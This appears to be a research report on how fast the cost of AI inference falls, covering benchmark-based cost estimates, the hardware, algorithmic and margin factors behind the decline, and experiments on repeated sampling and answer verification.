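| *The Price of Progress* | April 2024 to November 2025 | cost of a benchmark run, adjusted for score | 13 to 53 data points per test | 4.7× to 11.7× |
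| *The Price of Progress*, by score band | April 2024 to November 2025 | cost of a benchmark run within a band | cheapest models in each band | 1.7× to 31× |
| Roodman and Bye | about three years to 2026 | cost per question at a fixed score | 5 benchmarks | 13× (75× at first, 4.7× after two years) |
| WeirdML | mid-2023 to mid-2025 | cost per task at a fixed score | 19 tasks, 11 score levels | 33× to 146× |
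| CatalystNeuro | year to August 2026 | cost per task at a fixed index score | index frontier | about 30× |
| Artificial Analysis | September to November 2026 | cost per task at equal index score | 2 models | sevenfold in 75 days, too short to annualise |

Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from how long ago models first reached the capabilities in each sample. Studies that track each score for only a year or two after a model first reaches it mostly measure the fast early decline in cost. The MIT regression pools old and new performance levels and gets a lower rate. Roodman and Bye's 13× figure is an average over levels of different ages, and the range between their rates for the newest and oldest levels includes most of the other estimates.

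The estimated rate of decline also depends on the fitting method. Before *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried two methods on open-model prices in a LessWrong post, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*. Following the cheapest models in each score band showed prices falling about 12× a year, while a regression on a wider set of models showed 3× to 4×. They also found that input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices. People who run reasoning models many times pay mostly for output, so an average of the two prices makes their costs appear to fall faster than they do.

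Researchers also differ in whose price they use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) found that providers' prices for the same model often differ by a factor of ten. Epoch AI used the median provider's price for open-weight models in 2025, and the MIT group used the lowest. Either choice is reasonable if a study uses it throughout, but a series that starts with a typical provider and ends with the cheapest one could show a tenfold fall that no buyer experienced.

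When a capability's age isn't specified, the best-supported range for the fall in its cost is 5× to 13× a year. The fall is probably several times faster in the first year after the capability appears. After two years it is closer to 5×, and the lowest band in *The Price of Progress* suggests that it can drop below 2×. A thousandfold cost premium would take a little over four years to disappear at 5× a year, and two years and eight months at 13×.

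### Test scores and real work

All these rates assume that two models with the same score are equally useful. This may not hold, because the cheapest model at a given score is often a small one, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models seem to do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond from its index because the best models scored too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. It also gave more weight to tests whose questions it keeps private, to prevent gaming. Epoch AI's 2025 study, Erol and colleagues, *The Price of Progress*, and Roodman and Bye's example all use GPQA Diamond, so a flaw in the test would affect all four.

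Models with similar scores on the Intelligence Index can differ much more in practical work. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The Decoder gives their Intelligence Index scores as 60, 56 and 55. Claude Fable 5 therefore scored only five points higher than GPT-5.5 on the index, but its success rate on the freelance projects was two and a half times as high. None of these is a small, cheap model, so the result doesn't test Epoch AI's warning directly.

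A high test score doesn't guarantee satisfactory work. For the November 2026 Epoch AI report *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong tested six models on tasks from the organization's own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that score highest on Epoch AI's capability index.

Some evidence also suggests that cheaper models' gains carry over to unfamiliar tests. When GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol, it gained four points on the Intelligence Index and four on AA-Briefcase, the set of simulated office projects, whose questions are private. Tuning to published questions would have raised the index score more than the AA-Briefcase score. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol was five points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the index but only one point behind on a new robotics test, where it scored 78 to Astra's 79. However, Sol is a mid-priced model, and OpenAI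 sells Luna for far less. We can infer little from these results about the cheapest models, which determine the price of reaching lower scores.

Some real work has become cheaper. Dichter's team uses a model to read about 10,000 scientific papers and decide whether each one reused data from a public archive. One pass cost a little over $100 at August 2026 prices, using a model about as capable as the best of that spring. In March the same pass would have cost several thousand dollars. The task suits a cheap model because it consists of many short, separate judgements. A brittle model may do worse on long projects, where one mistake can spoil everything that follows.

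Checking the AI's output adds a cost that the benchmark studies leave out. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary argued that open-ended work also requires retries, supporting software and a person who approves the result, so its total cost should fall much more slowly than 13× a year. Suppose a job takes $10 of AI use and $5 of human checking. After a year at 13×, the AI use costs $0.77, but the whole job still costs $5.77, only 2.6× less than before. After two years the total is $5.06, and further falls in the price of AI can save at most $0.06. An automatic verifier avoids most of the checking cost, so cheap repeated sampling affects tasks with such a verifier the most.

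Cost-of-pass can be used to estimate how much it matters when a test score overstates a model's ability. If a cheap model matches an expensive one on the test but succeeds half as often at the real task, each real success costs twice as much as one would expect from the score. If prices fall 13× a year, they offset that difference in about three months. If the cheap model succeeds a tenth as often, this takes about eleven months. If it can't do the real task at all, its cost-of-pass is infinite however far its price falls, and users have to wait for a better model at the same price.

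## Studies of why the cost falls

The price of an answer is the product of four quantities, and a fall in price has to come from at least one of them:

price of an answer = *c* × *n* × *T* × *m*

- *c* is the cost of a computation: what the seller spends on chips, electricity and buildings, divided by the number of useful arithmetic operations it gets for the money.
- *n* is the number of computations per token.
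- *T* is the number of tokens per answer.
- *m* is the seller's margin, here its price divided by its cost, so a value below 1 means a loss.

The yearly factors multiply too. If *c* falls 1.5× and *n* falls 3× in a year while the other two stay the same, the price falls 4.5×.

Appenzeller's comparison of GPT-3 with Llama 3.2 3B illustrates the formula. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and the Llama model has about 3.2 billion. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so *n* fell about 55-fold in three years. The price per token fell 1,000-fold, so cheaper computations and thinner margins together account for the remaining factor of about 18. Per year, the smaller model lowered the price by a factor of 3.8, and the other two changes lowered it by a factor of 2.6. Prices alone are not enough to separate those two changes, but OpenAI's margin in 2021 may well have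 been large, since it had no competitor at that level.

### Cheaper computations

AI chips improve steadily over the long run, though the pace varies from year to year. Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar rose about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chip performance has grown much faster than chip prices. Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as powerful as the P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016.

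These figures use the peak speeds on the chips' specification sheets, but a chip running a language model often works far below its peak. For each token it writes, it has to read all the model's parameters from memory, and it does only a little arithmetic with them. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing, a chip serving few users performs one or two operations for each byte it reads, although it is designed for 200 to 300. It therefore uses 1% or less of its arithmetic capacity.

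How fully a chip is used has a large effect on the cost per token. A chip that costs $3 an hour and can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running a model that needs 10¹¹ operations per token, would generate 36 million tokens an hour at full use, at about 8 cents per million. At 1% use, a million tokens would cost more than $8.

The main remedy is batching, in which the provider runs many users' requests together so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. Tom's Hardware explains in an article on a benchmark of serving costs that a provider has to choose between speed and low cost. Large batches make each user wait longer. Someone who runs a thousand attempts at one task overnight can accept that delay, so heavy sampling is well suited to large batches, the cheapest way to run a chip.

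Speculative decoding also gets more out of each reading of the parameters. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping them up to the first one it rejects. If each drafted token has an independent chance *a* of passing and the small model drafts *k* of them, one pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*)

tokens. With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, that is about 3.4 tokens instead of one. The saving shrinks in large batches, where the arithmetic units are already busy.

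Lower numerical precision means the chip has less data to read. Parameters stored in 4 bits rather than 16 need a quarter of the memory, at some risk to accuracy. Many chips also calculate faster on shorter numbers. Epoch AI's 49% figure excludes this gain because its measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long therefore gets the same rating.

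Engineers can also speed up chips already in use. Nvidia's GB300 systems generated 2.77 times as many tokens per chip on a reasoning test as they had at their debut six months earlier. Nutanix, a software company, reports this figure from an analysis by Steve McDowell of NAND Research, who attributes almost all of the gain to software. Another gain that large in the next six months is unlikely, because the easiest improvements come soon after a chip's release.

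Raw computing speed is therefore a poor measure of how much inference a chip can do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied this index to data on chip sales and found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6×, while computing capacity at 8-bit precision grew 2.6×. Much of both increases reflects the number of chips sold, but the ratio between them shows that each unit of 8-bit computing capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. If performance per dollar also rose 49%, a dollar of hardware bought about 2.6 times as much agent inference. This figure is rough, because the two estimates cover different periods and measure computing power differently, but it suggests that hardware may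 matter more than the 49% implies.

### Fewer computations per token

Inference costs money on every use, so the developer of a popular model can save money overall by training a small model on far more data than would be efficient if training were the only expense. The extra training costs more upfront, but a model with half the parameters needs about half the computation for each token it generates.

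Distillation, or training on a larger model's outputs, further improves small models. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) attributes the fall in the computing needed to reach a given score mainly to distillation. As the best models improve, they produce better training examples for small models, which can then reach scores that used to require a much larger model. Byrnes wrote the essay quickly and says he has no experience of training language models, but his explanation fits the pattern of prices, in which the cheapest model at a given score is often a small one released some months after a frontier model reached that score.

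A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about 6%, for each token. This percentage overstates the saving, because an ordinary "dense" model of equal quality would have far fewer than 671 billion parameters. Byrnes puts the gain in training efficiency at 2× to 3×. Whoever runs the model also has to keep every expert in memory, which is easy for a company with racks of chips but hard for someone with one graphics card.

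*The Price of Progress* found that, as of November 2025, mixture-of-experts models made up much of the cost-performance frontier among open-weight models at moderate and high cost. Dense models were better value at the lowest scores, but they levelled off at an error rate of about 40% on GPQA Diamond. The MIT group suggests that each expert must exceed some critical size to be useful. It also cautions that the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had better training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the design.

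Caching saves computation on text that the model has already read. While writing an answer, a model stores intermediate results for every earlier token, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. Providers can also keep these results between requests. This matters most for agents, which typically reread their whole history at every step. An agent that takes 100 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each reads about 5 million tokens in total, only 100,000 of them new. At GPT-6.2 Astra's input prices, that costs about $40 without caching and under $3 with it. Real agent work seems to be similar. In Quilici, Shan and Ibarra's *AgentX* (2026), a benchmark of AI hardware on long coding sessions, more than 95% of the input came from the cache.

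The stored results take up memory too, and with long texts they limit how many requests fit in a batch. Engineers have reduced this memory use by methods such as compressing the cache, storing it in small blocks so less space is wasted, and designing models that use only part of the earlier text.

Xiao, Cai, Zhao and colleagues measured the gain from smaller models directly in *Densing Law of LLMs*, first published in 2024. They defined a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Among open-weight models, the highest density doubled about every three and a half months, or roughly 11× a year.

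That is a much faster rate than prices suggest for open-weight models, and there are good reasons for costs to fall more slowly. A model with a tenth of the parameters still needs memory for its cache and has to pass data between chips. Density also depends on test scores, so a small model that its developer has tuned to the tests appears denser than it is. Zhu found that such effects can be large. Leaving out benchmarks with signs that models had seen the questions in training hardly changed the ranking of models but moved the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total quality-adjusted decline of 0.73.

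### Fewer tokens per answer

The clearest case of a falling token count is on FrontierMath. The cheaper model, o4-mini, used about 43 million tokens at high reasoning effort. GPT-5.2, which is more capable, reached the same score at low reasoning effort with about 5 million.

Since the cost fell only about 3-fold, each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much. Measured by token prices alone, this level of mathematics would have appeared to be getting more expensive, while a count of tokens alone would have put the fall in cost at about 25× a year instead of about 5×.

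Some of the token savings come from training. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Models have also become better at solving problems without writing out any reasoning, so they can skip steps that earlier models had to spell out. Epoch AI adds that this second improvement may require larger models. If so, *T* falls partly because *n* rises, and multiplying the best rates measured for each factor won't give a correct total.

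### Separating technology from hardware and competition

*The Price of Progress*, a paper from MIT, uses the prices of open-weight models to separate the causes. Any company with the right hardware can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. A fall in open-weight prices should then reflect better technology, and if prices across the whole market fall faster, the difference should reflect shrinking profit margins. The paper then divides the rate at which open-weight prices fell by the yearly improvement in hardware, and attributes what is left to algorithms.

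| Yearly fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight frontier models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Shrinking margins (first row ÷ second row) | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Algorithms, with hardware at 1.43× (as published) | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Algorithms, with hardware at 1.3× | 3.5× | 3.6× |
| Algorithms, with hardware at 1.49× | 3.1× | 3.1× |

The group took its hardware figure from an earlier Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which would mean dividing by 1.3. In its published results, the group instead divided by 1.43, the factor for a 30% yearly fall in cost (1 ÷ 0.7). The error makes little difference, since even Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% leaves about 3× a year attributable to algorithms.

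"Algorithms" here covers everything except chips and margins. Because the group measured the cost of running a whole test, the 3× includes smaller models, better training data, shorter reasoning and improvements in serving software. It also includes any hardware gain left out of the chip figure. If a dollar of hardware bought 2.6 times as much inference each year, as the rough calculation from Li's index suggests, algorithms would account for less than 2× a year.

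The estimate is also imprecise. The 90% interval for the algorithmic part runs from 1.5× to 6.8× on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4× to 7.9× on the mock AIME. The estimate depends, too, on following only the best-value models. Across all the open-weight models in the sample, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2× a year, less than the improvement in hardware alone.

*The Price of Progress* compares its estimate of 3× a year with work by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who found that models' energy efficiency improved 3.1× between 2023 and 2025, excluding hardware gains. That is only about 1.8× a year, which supports the lower end of the paper's interval better than its central estimate.

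Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the MIT estimate to help set the rate of efficiency progress in a model of AI research. Because that estimate rests on a small set of open models over a short period, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates of progress in training efficiency to get a rate of about 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli also notes that published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

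### Subsidies and margins

AI companies have lost a great deal of money, and their low prices may partly reflect subsidies from investors. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, raised this objection and guessed that the price curve would be much flatter if it included the companies' losses.

A subsidy lowers the price, but it makes the price fall faster only while the subsidy is growing. Prices fall at the same rate as costs whether a company always charges half its costs or all of them. For margins to explain the whole difference between a fall of 5× a year and one of 13× a year, sustained for three years, the ratio of price to cost would have had to shrink about 18-fold. Sellers would have had to go, for example, from charging four times their costs to charging less than a quarter of them. Some of that may have happened, since Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a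 premium when a capability is new, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Open-weight prices are a better test because hosting companies sell nearly the same product as their competitors. These companies may have investors too, but they have little hope of recovering early losses by raising prices later. On GPQA Diamond, open-weight prices fell almost as fast as prices across the whole market. On the mock AIME they fell far more slowly, at a rate of 4.7× compared with 11.7× for the whole market, so falling margins probably mattered there. The sudden price drop in the 40% to 60% band of GPQA Diamond scores also did not occur among open-weight models, and the MIT group suspects that competition caused it.

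Open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by a fairly steady margin. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the lag had been four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. A steady lag delays the fall in price without slowing it, whereas open-weight models could be a poor guide to the rest of the market if the lag were growing.

In Zhu's data, the price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year, while the quality-adjusted price roughly halved. Buyers therefore get most of the decline by switching to newer models. The cost of running an existing model has probably fallen too, but the data show that sellers rarely pass on those savings to its users.

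If investors stopped subsidizing closed models, their prices would rise, perhaps suddenly, but only once. The public can keep using existing open-weight models for about what they cost to run, whatever happens to their developers. It can't count on getting new ones, though, because the hosting price doesn't cover the cost of training.

Margins could also rise if demand for tokens outgrows the capacity to produce them. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that demand was growing much faster than capacity. If that continues, Epoch AI expects the price of frontier models to rise for those willing to pay, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper models. It does not expect those users to lose capabilities, because efficiency is improving quickly enough for small models to catch up with today's best. A shortage would still raise the price of renting chips, and therefore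 of hosting open-weight models.

### Gains that can't repeat

Some of the savings described above are limited. A provider that already stores parameters in 4 bits can shrink them by at most another factor of four, since each parameter takes up at least one bit. A chip that runs at half its peak speed can at most double its output. Providers can't sell below cost forever, and a model has to generate at least the answer itself.

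Byrnes makes this argument about engineering improvements in general. He guesses that, on a fixed set of chips, they might give a 20× gain over a hasty first version, and perhaps 3× over a version that engineers have already worked on for months. They can't keep growing to 100× and then 1,000×. A new generation of chips brings a new round of this work, but much of it only restores the efficiency that engineers had reached on the old chips. Counting that restored efficiency as algorithmic progress, on top of the new chips' higher peak speed, would count the same gain twice.

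Byrnes is equally doubtful that model design contributed much. He thinks changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer design that nearly all current language models use, have produced less than a tenfold gain in training efficiency since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, he looked at the cost of training a model to match GPT-2, which fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 seven years later. He roughly divides that 600-fold fall into 6× from hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. Training and inference costs may fall for different reasons, but Byrnes attributes the largest share of both declines to data.

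Byrnes still accepts the 3× a year for inference, because he thinks most of it comes from distillation, which can continue as long as there are better models to learn from. On this view, the falling cost of today's capabilities depends on progress at the frontier, because small models would soon run out of better examples to copy if the best models stopped improving.

The table combines Epoch AI's figure for chips with three possible rates for algorithms, holding margins constant.

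| Algorithms | Chips | Total per year | Time for a thousandfold premium to disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.49× | 4.5× | 4.6 years |
| 1.7× (progress at half speed) | 1.49× | 2.6× | 7.3 years |
| No further progress | 1.49× | 1.49× | 17 years |

The last row is too pessimistic for the next few years, since even Byrnes expects algorithms to keep lowering costs. But it shows that heavy sampling would stay expensive for a long time if only chips improved. Most of the case for a short-lived cost barrier depends on better algorithms, the factor researchers have measured least well.

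### How small a model can be

The most important limit may be the minimum size that Epoch AI expects general agents to need, which nobody has established. A limit of this kind would help explain why the cost of reaching low scores on GPQA Diamond now falls only 1.7× a year, compared with 31× for the highest scores. The models that reach low scores are already tiny, so developers can't shrink them much further.

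Agents are likely to reach the limit sooner than chatbots because small weaknesses add up over a long task. If a large model makes a fatal mistake on 0.1% of steps and a small one on 1%, almost nobody would notice the difference on a single question.

| Steps in the task | Large model succeeds | Small model succeeds | Extra attempts the small model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 1.1 times as many |
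| 200 | 82% | 13% | 6 times as many |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | about 8,500 times as many |

At 200 steps, the small model is better value if a run costs less than a sixth as much as one with the larger model, but at 1,000 steps it fails too often for any plausible difference in price to make up for it. Real agents do better than these figures suggest because they notice and correct many of their mistakes, though a small model may also be worse at noticing its own.

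The minimum model size probably differs from task to task. For short jobs that a program can check, such as sorting documents or answering exam questions, small models may keep getting cheaper for years. For long projects, the price may fall quickly until developers reach the smallest model that can do the work, and then fall only as fast as chips and serving software improve.

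## Experiments on heavy sampling

The cost of finishing a task by heavy sampling depends on how often a run succeeds and whether anyone can tell which runs succeeded. Since 2024, researchers have measured both by giving models far larger budgets than ordinary users do.

### Ways to spend more on one task

The simplest way to use more compute on a problem is to let the model reason for longer, so that it can try an approach and switch to another if the first fails, all within a single run. A user can also sample repeatedly and, if there is no verifier, keep the most common answer. In a search, a program scores partial solutions as the model writes them and uses the remaining compute on the most promising ones, much as chess programs look ahead through possible moves.

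Agents can also work as a team, as OpenAI's did on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. The agents working on the problem exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens in 88 hours. OpenAI's staff collected the most useful ideas from each group of agents and passed them to the others, so the attempts were not independent.

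At GPT-6 Astra's launch price, 130 billion output tokens would cost $6.5 million. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, used the same method to estimate a cost of $15 million for all the problems OpenAI tried in that effort. OpenAI ran a stronger, unreleased model with no public price, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars".

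### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

*P*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

As in the cost-of-pass formula, a user who stops at the first success needs 1/*p* attempts on average. Call this average *E*. The user always makes a first attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and the user starts again. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*.

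At *p* = 0.5%, the first success takes 200 attempts on average, but 200 attempts produce at least one success only 63% of the time. Solving the first formula for *k* gives the number of attempts needed for any chosen chance of success.

| Chance per attempt | Average attempts | For a 50% chance | For a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 5% | 20 | 14 | 59 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 139 | 598 |
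| 0.001% | 100,000 | about 69,000 | about 300,000 |

The average cost of a success is proportional to 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, so it rises without limit as *p* approaches zero. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. Then *p* is 10^−20, and at $1 an attempt a success costs nearly a million times the world's yearly economic output. Even if the price fell tenfold every year, that cost would take 17 years to fall to $1,000. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts, so a success costs about $8 at the same price per attempt. A task with *p* near zero remains unaffordable at any realistic price until a better model raises *p*.

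Users rarely know *p* in advance. If *n* attempts have all failed, *p* is probably below 3/*n*, because a higher *p* would have produced at least one success 95% of the time. But *p* could be just under that limit or zero, and the two cases call for very different budgets. Similarly, *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) argues that *n* attempts per problem on a benchmark do not determine the success rate for more than *n* attempts, however many problems the benchmark contains. Often, no one can estimate the cost of another success until the first has occurred. After one of its models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, OpenAI (2026) first checked the proof, then measured how often its models succeeded with different amounts of computing.

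The formula is also inaccurate if *p* is an average over problems of different difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta that solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

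### Large Language Monkeys

The best-known experiment on repeated sampling is *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, July 2024). The researchers ran open-weight models 10,000 times on each problem in four sets of mathematics and programming problems. They also ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 times on each of the 300 software bugs in SWE-bench Lite. They measured coverage, the share of problems solved in at least one attempt.

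On SWE-bench Lite, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43% with one attempt per bug. Brown and colleagues also compared the costs of three models using the same supporting software. The table adds total costs for one and 250 DeepSeek attempts, calculated from the price per attempt.

| Model | Attempts per bug | Bugs solved | Cost for all 300 bugs | Cost per solved bug |
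|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 1 | 15.9% | $2.16 | $0.05 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 250 | 56% | $540 | $3.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

Five attempts with DeepSeek, the weak model, solved more bugs than one attempt with either strong model and cost less than a third as much. Its lead would have been larger at equal cost, since one Claude attempt cost as much as 23 DeepSeek attempts. The $540 is the cost of running all 250 attempts on every bug, so a user who stops at the first success on each bug would pay less.

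An attempt counted as a solution if it passed the benchmark's own tests, but a programmer with a new bug may have no such tests. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of the bugs had tests that gave different results on the same code. On CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had tests that rejected some correct solutions.

Even very weak models improved. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests with 10,000 attempts. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Some of the MATH gain may be luck, because only the final answer counts and 10,000 guesses can cover many small whole numbers. On CodeContests, where a guess can't pass, none of the eight Pythia models solved any problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models were trained on too little code.

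For most models and tests, coverage *c* roughly followed the curve

*c* ≈ exp(*ak*^*b*)

where *a* and *b* are negative numbers fitted to the data. As *k* grows, *ak*^*b* shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100%, but much more slowly than the formula for a single problem implies. Schaeffer and colleagues explained the slow approach in 2025 by the spread of difficulty within a benchmark. The first attempts solve the easy problems, and each later batch works on what remains, which includes many problems with a tiny *p*.

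### Picking out the right attempt

Coverage counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which attempt solved it. To see how much this matters, Brown and colleagues removed the automatic check on two sets of mathematics problems and tried choosing answers by majority vote, by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts per problem, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

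Voting selects the model's most common answer. If the model gives the right answer in 5% of attempts and the same wrong one in 20%, more attempts only make the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting helps when the right answer is already the most common. It raised the score of Google's Minerva on MATH from 33.6% to 50.3%, according to 2026 lecture slides from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R, but the gains stopped before 100 attempts.

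Most real verifiers lie somewhere between a vote and a perfect check. Suppose a verifier accepts a right attempt with probability *τ* and a wrong one with probability *f*, and the user picks at random among the accepted attempts. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability *a* = *τp*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = *τp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Iyengar shows that the chance of ending up with a right answer after *k* attempts is

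*S*(*k*) = (*a* ÷ *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*)

The first factor is the share of accepted attempts that are right, and more attempts do not change it. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts anything, which approaches 1 as attempts accumulate. With *p* = 0.5%, a verifier that accepts every right attempt and 1% of wrong ones has a ceiling of 33%, because about two-thirds of the attempts it accepts are wrong, however many the user pays for. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) warned that unit tests and AI judges have this problem because they accept some wrong solutions.

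If a better model raises *p* to 5%, the ceiling with the same verifier is 84%. The real gain may be smaller. On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar found that tests accept a larger share of wrong answers from more capable models. Adding more AI judges doesn't reliably solve the problem either. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

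Better verifiers seem possible. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's worked solutions that reached the correct final answer to school mathematics problems. They found the reasoning sound in more than 90% of them, even on problems the model rarely solved. A good enough verifier could therefore select for sound reasoning rather than the most common answer. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines several weak verifiers into a stronger one. The combined verifier still needs at least one correct attempt to choose from, and it has to rank a correct attempt first.

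### What current models gain from a larger budget

Models in 2024 wrote short answers, so the obvious way to use more compute on them was to make repeated attempts. Reasoning models and agents can also use a lot of compute in one run. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026, with limits of 5 million to 30 million tokens per run. Each model could submit answers repeatedly within a run, and in half of the runs it was told whether each answer was right.

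The third column of the table gives the average gain, in percentage points, from raising the usual budget to the larger one. The last two columns compare one long run with ten runs that together use the same number of tokens.

| Test | Usual and larger budget (tokens) | Gain | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
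| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a lower baseline and reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these tests by about 25%.

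On HealthBench, a longer run barely helped, but ten fresh starts helped a great deal. Nearly all the long runs ended because the model kept repeating its answer, whereas a fresh start can produce a different one. However, the ten-run column shows a success if any of the ten answers is good enough, and on HealthBench only a marking guide written by doctors can show which one that is. A patient without the guide would benefit much less from ten answers. The one-run results are also generous, because McFadyen and colleagues credited each run with its best submission, even when the model had no feedback.

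Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. AISI observes that extra computing appears to help most where agents can check their own work, as in programming, cybersecurity and mathematics. This matters for misuse because an attacker can often see whether a break-in has worked, while testing a design for a biological agent would require a laboratory.

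Newer models tended to gain less from splitting their budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A short run can end before the model has done the necessary work. AISI found that the minimum number of tokens needed for a successful run rises with the time the task would take a skilled person. Roughly, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, a billion tokens cost from $400, if they are all cached input, to $40,000, if they are all output. Making 200 attempts at a week-long task therefore costs far more than making 200 attempts at an exam question.

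McFadyen and colleagues also compared successive generations of models. Newer models solved more of the problems on all six test sets, including one on cybersecurity. On five of the six, they also solved the problems they could solve more reliably. The number of tokens per solved problem fell on only four. Much of the progress therefore came from a higher *p* rather than from shorter attempts.

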